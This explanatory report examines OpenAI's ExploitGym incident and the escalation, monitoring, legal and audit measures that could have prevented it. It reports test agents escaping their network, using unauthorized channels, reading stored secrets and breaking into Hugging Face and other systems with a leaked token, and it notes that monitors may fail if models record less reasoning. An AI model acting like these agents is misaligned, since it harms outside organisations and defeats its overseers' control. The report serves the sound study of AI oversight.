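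On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A pause within half an hour of the alert would have come more than two hours before that. However, staff might not have known what to pause, because the alert concerned unusual account activity and they only later connected it to ExploitGym. OpenAI is therefore also developing tools that can halt all tests of a certain type at once.

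### What needed a rule and what needed a monitor

People already had the warnings of late May, 27 June and 5 July, and better rules could have changed what they did next without any new technology.

The sighting in May left the most time to act, about six weeks before the attack, and came while OpenAI was still training the models. The company later found that during one training run behind the main research model, agents shared data through unauthorized channels more and more often. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while an earlier board existed. If the May team had been required to report what it saw, OpenAI might have closed the board before training reinforced the habit. In the risk formula, a warning that early can reduce *m*, the chance that dangerous behaviour arises.

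A pause on 27 June would have left two weeks, but by itself it might have achieved little, because OpenAI could have restarted the same test two days later. The decision to resume on 7 July was probably the best remaining chance. If the rules had required a list of everything unusual the agents had done since May before any restart, the responders' finding of 27 June would have been on it, and the leaders could have kept the tests closed or run them under a monitor.

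From 8 to 18 July, nobody at OpenAI had a warning to pass on, so no escalation procedure could have helped. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running in July.

This is plausible because the agents were open about what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." OpenAI had also used such monitoring successfully before. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* summarizes an earlier report on a monitor that reviewed tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents. The monitor caught every incident that employees had reported, and others that they had missed. But OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for the July tests.

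The finding still deserves some caution because OpenAI made the estimate itself, after using lessons from the attack to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. A monitor will naturally do well on the case its makers studied. "More than a day" might also have been too late for another victim, because on 9 July the agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Future models may also write down less of their reasoning.

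A page alone would not have stopped anything either. The company's on-call staff had seen a similar message board on 27 June and let the test continue, and without the 30-minute rule they could have given the same advice again. The rule also depended on a monitor, because otherwise the staff would have had nothing to examine until 19 July. To prevent the attack after 8 July, OpenAI needed both the monitor and the rule, whereas in May and June a clear rule about whom to tell might have been enough.

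### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents in the preceding weeks, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The state still has to prove these allegations, although OpenAI's own account supports the claim about missed signs.

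The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were. Attacks on other companies would be alarming, but if these were brief escapes in millions of runs, and staff caught them all quickly, the figure might show that the company was good at finding them. The complaint describes several serious cases, including attacks on a foreign government's health databases. The state says it cannot give a full account because OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages.

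OpenAI disputes this description. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. It promised to keep working with the attorney general. It also objected that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. Anthropic's break-ins support that last point, but it is a weak defence against the claim about escalation, because other companies' accidents don't explain why OpenAI's tests continued after 27 June. The independent report states that it did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

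The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face the next day revealed the connection. In both accounts, the attack had ended about a week before OpenAI found out.

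The state is suing under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Smalley reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would pay $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total depends on how the court counts violations, but an order to change how the company runs its tests would probably matter more than the money. Other states are investigating too. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

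### Going over a manager's head

Warnings normally go through the people who run the work, and they may have decided to continue it. An engineer who disagreed with the advice of 27 June would have needed another route. The anonymous channel that California requires for safety staff is one, but its reports need to reach directors only once a quarter.

That schedule is too slow for an emergency. A report made on 27 June could lawfully have reached the directors long after the agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. The channel is better suited to lasting problems, such as a team that regularly runs tests without a monitor. When a test is already going wrong, an engineer needs a phone number that someone with the authority to stop it will answer, even at night.

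Anonymity also gives limited protection when few people know the facts. If six engineers have seen a message board and one of them reports it, a manager can probably guess who it was. Legal protection against retaliation then matters more than anonymity. Neither would necessarily have helped in May, because nobody has suggested that the team kept quiet out of fear. Its members may not have realized that what they saw was important, or they may have told someone who didn't realize it.

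Little public evidence shows how often AI companies' staff use these channels or what happens to their reports. The best-known case of an employee going to directors is older and disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that he had given board members a memo about weak protection against foreign spies. He said he received a formal warning for it and that the company later cited it as a major reason for dismissing him. OpenAI said that raising these concerns had not led to his departure. It also emerged in 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing their shares. The company dropped these terms after they became public.

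Some people still go to the press. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard for revealing AI alignment* describes a Reuters report on a separate incident in Germany. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI had learned of the incident weeks earlier. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation and outlined a plan to be more open about such incidents. If the two sources were employees, they either distrusted the internal channel or had tried it without success. A regulator would want to know which, but outsiders can't tell.

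Better evidence comes from other companies. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied reports that employees of American companies had made through internal hotlines. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. The hotlines may not explain all of this, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. But the result suggests that a company should worry more if it gets no reports than if it gets many.

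Aviation also has a way to get people to report their own mistakes. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. An AI company could make the same promise to an engineer who accidentally left a test network open. Without that promise, the person who knows most about the fault has the strongest reason to fix it quietly, and nobody else learns from it.

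### False alarms and the cost of stopping

A procedure that stops work at every alarm will soon lose the support of the people who have to follow it. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent runs a month and catches nine of the ten dangerous ones. How often work stops then depends mostly on how often the monitor flags harmless runs.

| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
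|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 | Under 1% |

In the first case, the staff on call get an alarm every day or two and have good reason to take each one seriously. In the second, they get more than 30 a day. Spending half an hour on each would take about 500 hours a month, nearly all of it on harmless runs. They will probably start to dismiss alarms after a glance, including the nine that matter.

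Stopping for an alarm that is probably false can still be worthwhile. Suppose pausing a test costs $50,000 and continuing despite a real alarm causes $5 million in damage. If a pause would prevent all the damage, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1%. A rule requiring staff to pause unless they can show that an alarm is false would make sense with the better monitor, but with the worse one it would cost slightly more than it saved.

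The company may calculate differently, because others bear much of the damage. If OpenAI's agents break into another company's servers, that company has to repair them. A developer that expects to bear only $500,000 of the $5 million will pause only if the chance of damage is at least 10%. When the chance is between 1% and 10%, pausing is better overall but worse for the developer. This is the best argument for putting the default in law instead of leaving it to the company, although a regulator would have only rough estimates of these numbers.

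The disruption also depends on what has to stop. Delaying one hacking test for a day holds up some results, while stopping a large training run leaves expensive computers idle and may delay a product. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the two-week pause in August was OpenAI's first pause of any part of AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of research jobs also remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI described the cost and delays as significant.

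Pausing ExploitGym on 27 June would have caused little disruption by comparison. The responders could not have known what would follow, and most similar alarms probably lead to nothing. But a company can make the decision to pause easier by making false alarms less disruptive. If its systems save a test's progress when someone pauses it, a false alarm delays the test by half an hour, and the engineer on call can protect other people's servers without sacrificing a colleague's experiment.

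## Telling real compliance from paperwork

In June 2026 OpenAI had a written plan for escalating AI safety incidents and staff on call at weekends. An inspector who checked only whether these existed would have found nothing wrong two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the danger of paper compliance, which means meeting the wording of a duty without changing any decision that affects risk. A company can arrive at it without anyone lying, through a series of reasonable steps taken by people who believe they are doing their jobs.

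### How a duty becomes a document

The sociologist Lauren Edelman traced these steps in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it, so personnel managers and lawyers had to decide what compliance would look like. They chose measures that outsiders could see, such as written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Employers copied one another until these measures became standard. Judges then began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether the grievance procedures had helped any employees.

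Edelman called this "legal endogeneity" because the companies a law regulates end up supplying its meaning. Her 2011 paper with four colleagues, *When Organizations Rule*, examined about a thousand federal decisions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures.

An AI law could develop in the same way. Suppose a statute requires "adequate procedures for escalating warnings". A developer's lawyers take this to mean a written procedure and an hour of training a year. The state's inspectors can't judge a monitoring system, so they ask for the procedure and the training records, much as California's workplace inspectors mostly checked whether an employer had a written programme. Other developers copy the first. After an accident, the company shows a court that its procedure matched the industry's usual practice, even though nobody has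 checked whether an engineer working at night could reach someone with the power to stop a test.

The EU Code of Practice presumes that a company has allocated responsibilities clearly if it fills four roles. This gives companies certainty about how to comply, but it also lets them fill the roles with people who have no influence.

Some compliance structures do change outcomes. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) covers diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making particular people or committees responsible for progress did more, and training worked better where employers had also done that. Those employers may have cared more about diversity to begin with, but the result suggests that inspectors should look first for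 a person who is accountable for the outcome.

Safety researchers have described a similar problem from inside companies. In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Andrew Rae and David Provan separate the things people do in the name of safety from the actual prevention of harm. They divide safety work into four kinds, which would look something like this at an AI company:

- Social: the chief executive tells a staff meeting that safety comes first.
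- Demonstrated: the company prepares a report to convince a regulator.
- Administrative: an engineer fills in a form before each hacking test.
- Physical: somebody disconnects the test network from the internet.

Only the last of these changes the hazard directly. The others may help, for example if the form makes the engineer check the connection. Rae and Provan argue that organizations often assume such work helps without testing whether it does, and keep doing it because it reassures people. A safety team can therefore be fully occupied without changing the hazard.

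### Facebook's privacy programme

Technology companies have long been subject to such duties. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Facebook of sharing information it had told users they could keep private. Facebook settled by agreeing to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and to have an independent assessor report on it every two years for 20 years. It hired the accounting firm PwC as the assessor.

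Facebook designed the programme's controls, and PwC tested whether they were working. In 2014 a researcher's personality quiz, which about 270,000 people installed, collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of them friends of the people who had taken it. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015. PwC's report covering February 2015 to February 2017 still concluded that the privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance.

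PwC may have been right about the controls it tested. An assessor can confirm that every outside developer accepted a company's required data policy, even while one of those developers is selling the data. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had failed to screen developers properly and had enforced its rules unevenly, partly according to how much a developer was worth to it. To find this, an assessor would have had to follow the data or compare how Facebook treated large and small developers. The lawyer Megan Gray argued in 2018 that these assessments were not audits in the usual sense, since assessors could rely heavily on what managers told them.

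In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to accept a stricter order. Its assessor must now gather facts and do its own sampling and testing, rather than rely mainly on managers' assertions. The FTC approves the assessor and can remove it. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme, though the company, by then called Meta, disputed the agency's case. The stricter order also had more requirements that Facebook could fail, so the findings don't show whether privacy had become better or worse. But an assessor was finally reporting problems to the regulator, which is the main reason to have one.

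### OpenAI's two frameworks

The FTC could hold Facebook to an order the agency had negotiated, whereas California's SB 53 mostly holds developers to promises they wrote themselves. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less.

OpenAI now has two safety frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the EU, and names it as its official framework under SB 53. The two differ in several ways that matter for misalignment.

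| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main kinds of danger | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Harm it aims to prevent | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
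| A model at the highest level of danger | Halt development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | Do not deploy it if the remaining risk is unacceptable; no explicit duty to halt development |
| Models used only inside the company | Covers important internal agents | Covers them "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight |
| Outside testers | OpenAI will work with them if it decides that a model warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
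| Who judges the safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides | The same panel advises on a written justification; the legal department oversees changes to the framework |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down" version of the older one. That criticism is fair on the duty to halt development and on internal models, which are both central to misalignment. The group's complaint about outside testing is weaker, because the older text also lets OpenAI decide when testing is needed. The newer framework is also stronger in places. It covers much smaller disasters, makes loss of control a separate category, and requires OpenAI to record the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

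OpenAI has been weakening its promise of outside checks for longer than this comparison suggests. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) stated that independent third parties "will" audit the company's evaluations. By 2025 the promise of outside checks applied only if OpenAI decided that a model warranted them, and in 2026 "will" became "may". The 2023 version also provided for a monthly risk report to the board. The 2025 version instead lets the board's safety committee ask for reports, a change missing from its list of main revisions.

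The promise to halt development therefore seems to lie outside the document California can most easily enforce. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and covered practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's pause in training over Astra in August partly supports this claim, since nothing in the newer framework clearly required the pause.

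What followed shows how much discretion a voluntary promise leaves the company that made it. The older framework requires a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards for critical models, and the company had expected to update the text before any model reached that level. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and *Path to Astra*, which it published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. Not For Private Gain objected that the framework still contained no safeguards for such models. OpenAI had described its safeguards in public statements, and Axios had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. Because OpenAI both wrote the promise and applies it, it decides whether a statement on a website counts as specifying safeguards.

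Setting a legal minimum for safety frameworks seems better than making every published safety promise enforceable, because companies would then publish fewer promises. If the law required each framework to state when the company will halt development and who decides, no developer could gain by leaving that out. A developer could still set the danger level for a halt too high, so somebody outside the company would need the power to reject that level.

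### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of SB 53's duty to follow a framework came in February 2026, three months before OpenAI published the narrower document. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for hacking ability, one level below critical. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had skipped the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reported the complaint and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

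The dispute is about how to read two neighbouring columns of a table in the framework. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale, with no further condition. The risk column mentions hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI reads the risk column as limiting the safeguards column. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards weren't required because GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

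The critics seem to have the better reading of the safeguards column. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the text came out, also said that the column "probably" requires misalignment safeguards at this level, and its writer had no stake in the later argument. But the word "probably" gives OpenAI some support too, and the framework elsewhere lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy.

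OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument. Its framework accepts a lack of autonomy as one of five ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. The company could have agreed that the duty applied, put its evidence about autonomy into a safeguards report, and let its advisory group judge whether that was enough. Instead, it interpreted the framework so that the duty never applied. Its evidence was also indirect, since it acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and used substitute measures. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own.

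California has announced no finding on the complaint, and the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had put the same safeguards in place. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation of that attack and broader monitoring of whether AI companies obey state law. The California Attorney General's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies, but the title page doesn't cite SB 53. Perhaps the state finds it easier to prove that OpenAI misled people than that it interpreted its own table incorrectly.

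A second complaint from the Midas Project concerns OpenAI's newer framework, in which the company describes sorting the danger from its models into three tiers for each kind of risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. OpenAI had assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was confident that it complied with the law.

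The text gives OpenAI a partial defence. It commits the company to using the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and to publishing "details" of its assessments, without saying that these must include a tier. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether assigning a tier to Astra was practicable. The substance of the complaint is harder to answer, because OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents and its report on a much more capable model had no section on the danger of losing control.

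Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of a law it had once opposed. A stricter law would also bind its competitors and reduce the advantage of having a narrow framework.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

An outsider who checks whether a company follows its safety framework can't do much if the framework itself is weak. Internal auditors can do more because they may also assess whether the controls are adequate. They work for the company but not for the teams they examine, and they report to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that internal audit is standard at listed companies and banks. They found little evidence that any outside check on AI developers yet covered how the whole company is run, or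 whether it follows its safety framework.

They divide the work into three levels:

| Level | What auditors would examine | How soon the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and filters work | Quickly | High |
| System | Whether access controls, logs, monitors and incident response work in practice | At a medium pace | Medium |
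| Governance | Who may release a model, overrule an objection or escalate a warning | Slowly | Low |

A company that wanted to save money would start with governance audits, at the bottom of this table. They are cheap partly because an auditor can do much of the work by reading charts, minutes and policies, which also makes them the most likely to turn into paperwork. OpenAI's failure to pass on news of the message board fell between the lower two levels. To find such a gap, an auditor would have had to trace an actual warning from the person who saw it to the person who needed it.

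Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, with a permanent head of audit inside the company and outside technical specialists. The head of audit can see secrets that a company wouldn't show to a contractor, while the specialists depend less on the company's goodwill. It is also hard to decide how often to audit. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, according to figures they cite, so a yearly audit would miss about two out of three releases unless auditors also looked at earlier ones. More frequent audits take up more of the safety team's time.

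The reporting line matters most when the auditors find something serious. In 2002 internal auditors at the American telephone company WorldCom, led by Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. The finance chief asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She went to the head of the board's audit committee instead, and the company soon admitted to $3.8 billion of false accounting.

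An AI company's auditors would have a harder time than financial auditors, because accounting has rules that settle most disputes and AI safety has few. The company would also still pay their salaries, and the board could ignore them. Gomez and colleagues rely on argument to compare these designs, since no frontier developer has published results from such a team. A law could make the auditors harder to ignore by requiring the board to answer each serious finding in writing and show the regulator its answer.

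### Checking what people do

Auditors and inspectors can use several checks that look at conduct, and a company could manipulate any of them.

| Check | What it measures | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Whether controls work, in the view of people who don't run them | Limit auditors to policies, or leave awkward subjects for next year |
| Unannounced drill with a planted warning sign | Whether staff recognize a warning, pass it on and act | Tip off the people on duty, or plant a sign nobody could miss |
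| Time from alert to stop | How quickly people act on a warning | Start the clock late, or report only the average |
| Log of overruled objections | How often managers go ahead against advice, and why | Settle disagreements by telephone, or record an objection as a question |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people know the rules and feel able to use them | Choose the interviewees, or coach them |

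The attack on Hugging Face shows how much a measured response time depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, but 22 days after the alert of 27 June. Averages can also mislead. If a company stops 99 tests in ten minutes each and the hundredth takes five hours, its average is about 13 minutes, well within a 30-minute limit. A regulator should choose the starting point itself and ask for the slowest cases.

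A log of overruled objections is reliable only if people are willing to object in writing. An empty log could mean that managers always listen or that people have stopped objecting, and interviews can help to show which. An inspector could pick ten engineers from the payroll and ask each one when they last disagreed with a decision to go ahead, and what happened next. If four describe overruled objections that are missing from the log, the log is incomplete. These questions are better than asking whether staff "feel comfortable" raising concerns, because everyone knows the expected answer to that.

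Drills are the most direct check because they test whether a duty produces its intended result. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners had procedures and training, and a review of the paperwork could hardly have revealed a 96% failure rate.

A surprise inspection reveals less about normal practice if staff know it is happening. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena (2017) studied unannounced inspections of American hospitals, which last several days. Among patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. This small difference suggests that staff took more care while inspectors were present. A drill at an AI company should therefore look like an ordinary alert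 until it is over.

OpenAI once planned something close to this. Its 2023 framework called for safety drills at least once a year, partly to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". The 2025 version gave drills a lower priority than continuous attempts to break the company's safeguards. Those attempts don't test whether a tired engineer will interrupt a colleague's experiment. A drill in May 2026 would at least have tested the step that failed, though nobody can know whether it would have changed the advice of 27 June.

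### One escalation duty, checked twice

In this invented example, a law requires a developer to have and follow this rule: "The engineer on duty must stop a test within 30 minutes of any sign that an agent has left its test network, unless the sign proves false. The engineer must tell the head of safety within an hour."

An inspector first reviews the documents, and the company passes. It has a clear procedure, which its head of safety signed in March, and 97% of the staff concerned have completed the training. The duty roster has no gaps, and the records list eight alerts in the past year, all closed within 30 minutes.

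The inspector then arranges a drill with the chair of the board's safety committee and one security engineer, who makes sure nothing dangerous can happen. They plant a false record of an agent contacting an outside server.

| Time on Saturday | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The planted record sets off an alert |
| 02:04 | The engineer on duty opens it |
| 02:20 | She decides that it is probably a logging fault and closes the alert as "under observation" |
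| 03:10 | A second planted record appears, and she sends the research lead a message asking whether she may pause the test |
| 07:45 | The research lead wakes up and tells her to let the test finish |
| 09:00 | The organizers end the drill, and nobody has told the head of safety |

The drill shows why the figures in the documents looked good. Staff had closed all eight earlier alerts on time, but they could close an alert without establishing that it was false. The engineer also believed she needed the research lead's permission to stop the test, although the procedure let her stop it alone. When the organizers called the number listed for the head of safety, they reached her predecessor. The company can correct the number that morning, but it will take longer to convince engineers that nobody will blame them for stopping a test.

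The document review was still useful. If the company had had no procedure, the drill would have shown confusion, but not whether the rule was missing or ignored. Only the documents could show whether the company had written conditions for restarting a test. It makes sense to read the procedure before testing it.

One successful drill is weak evidence that a procedure works. If the procedure fails on one night in five, a single drill has a 20% chance of exposing the problem. Five drills on different nights have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5), and ten have an 89% chance. But with too many drills, staff might mistake a real alarm for an exercise, so the company has to insist that people treat every alarm as real until told otherwise.

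If one failed drill leads to a large fine, managers have a strong reason to warn the engineer on duty beforehand. A regulator could instead use the first failure to learn what needs fixing, and punish a company that warns its staff or fails in the same way again after promising a repair.

### What the checks cost

Every check takes staff time, and qualified safety staff are scarce. Suppose a team of 20 has to write a framework, quarterly summaries for California, a report for the EU and answers for an auditor in Illinois. If each member spends one day a week on this, the company loses the equivalent of four full-time researchers. That time is well spent if the writing uncovers faults, as it did when Anthropic found a break-in while preparing material for METR, but not if the team just copies the same paragraphs into four templates.

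Such work also tends to accumulate. In *Safety clutter* (2018), Rae, Provan and two colleagues describe procedures that add nothing to safety but survive because nobody wants to be the person who removed a safety rule. After an accident, organizations usually add a new form and hardly ever remove an old one. A regulator could counteract this by asking companies each year which decisions each required document had changed, and dropping any requirement that nobody could connect to a decision over several years. It would have to exempt documents about rare emergencies, which may be valuable without being used.

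Companies and regulators can also avoid some duplication. OpenAI sensibly wrote one framework for both California and the EU, but it kept a separate danger scale for its own decisions, so its staff must now apply two sets of categories to every model. The complaint about missing tiers arose because staff reported on only one set. Using a single set would reduce both the paperwork and the disputes with outsiders.

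The burden is heaviest for small developers because much of the work is the same regardless of company size. Documents that occupy three people full time take up 1% of a staff of 300 but 10% of a staff of 30. This is a good reason for California to reserve its main duties for large developers, but a less convincing one for exempting smaller companies from every check, since a small company with enough computing power could also train a dangerous model. A drill might suit such a company better than a long framework. One engineer can plant a false alert in an afternoon, and a company of 30 people should find out within minutes whether anybody is willing to stop the test.
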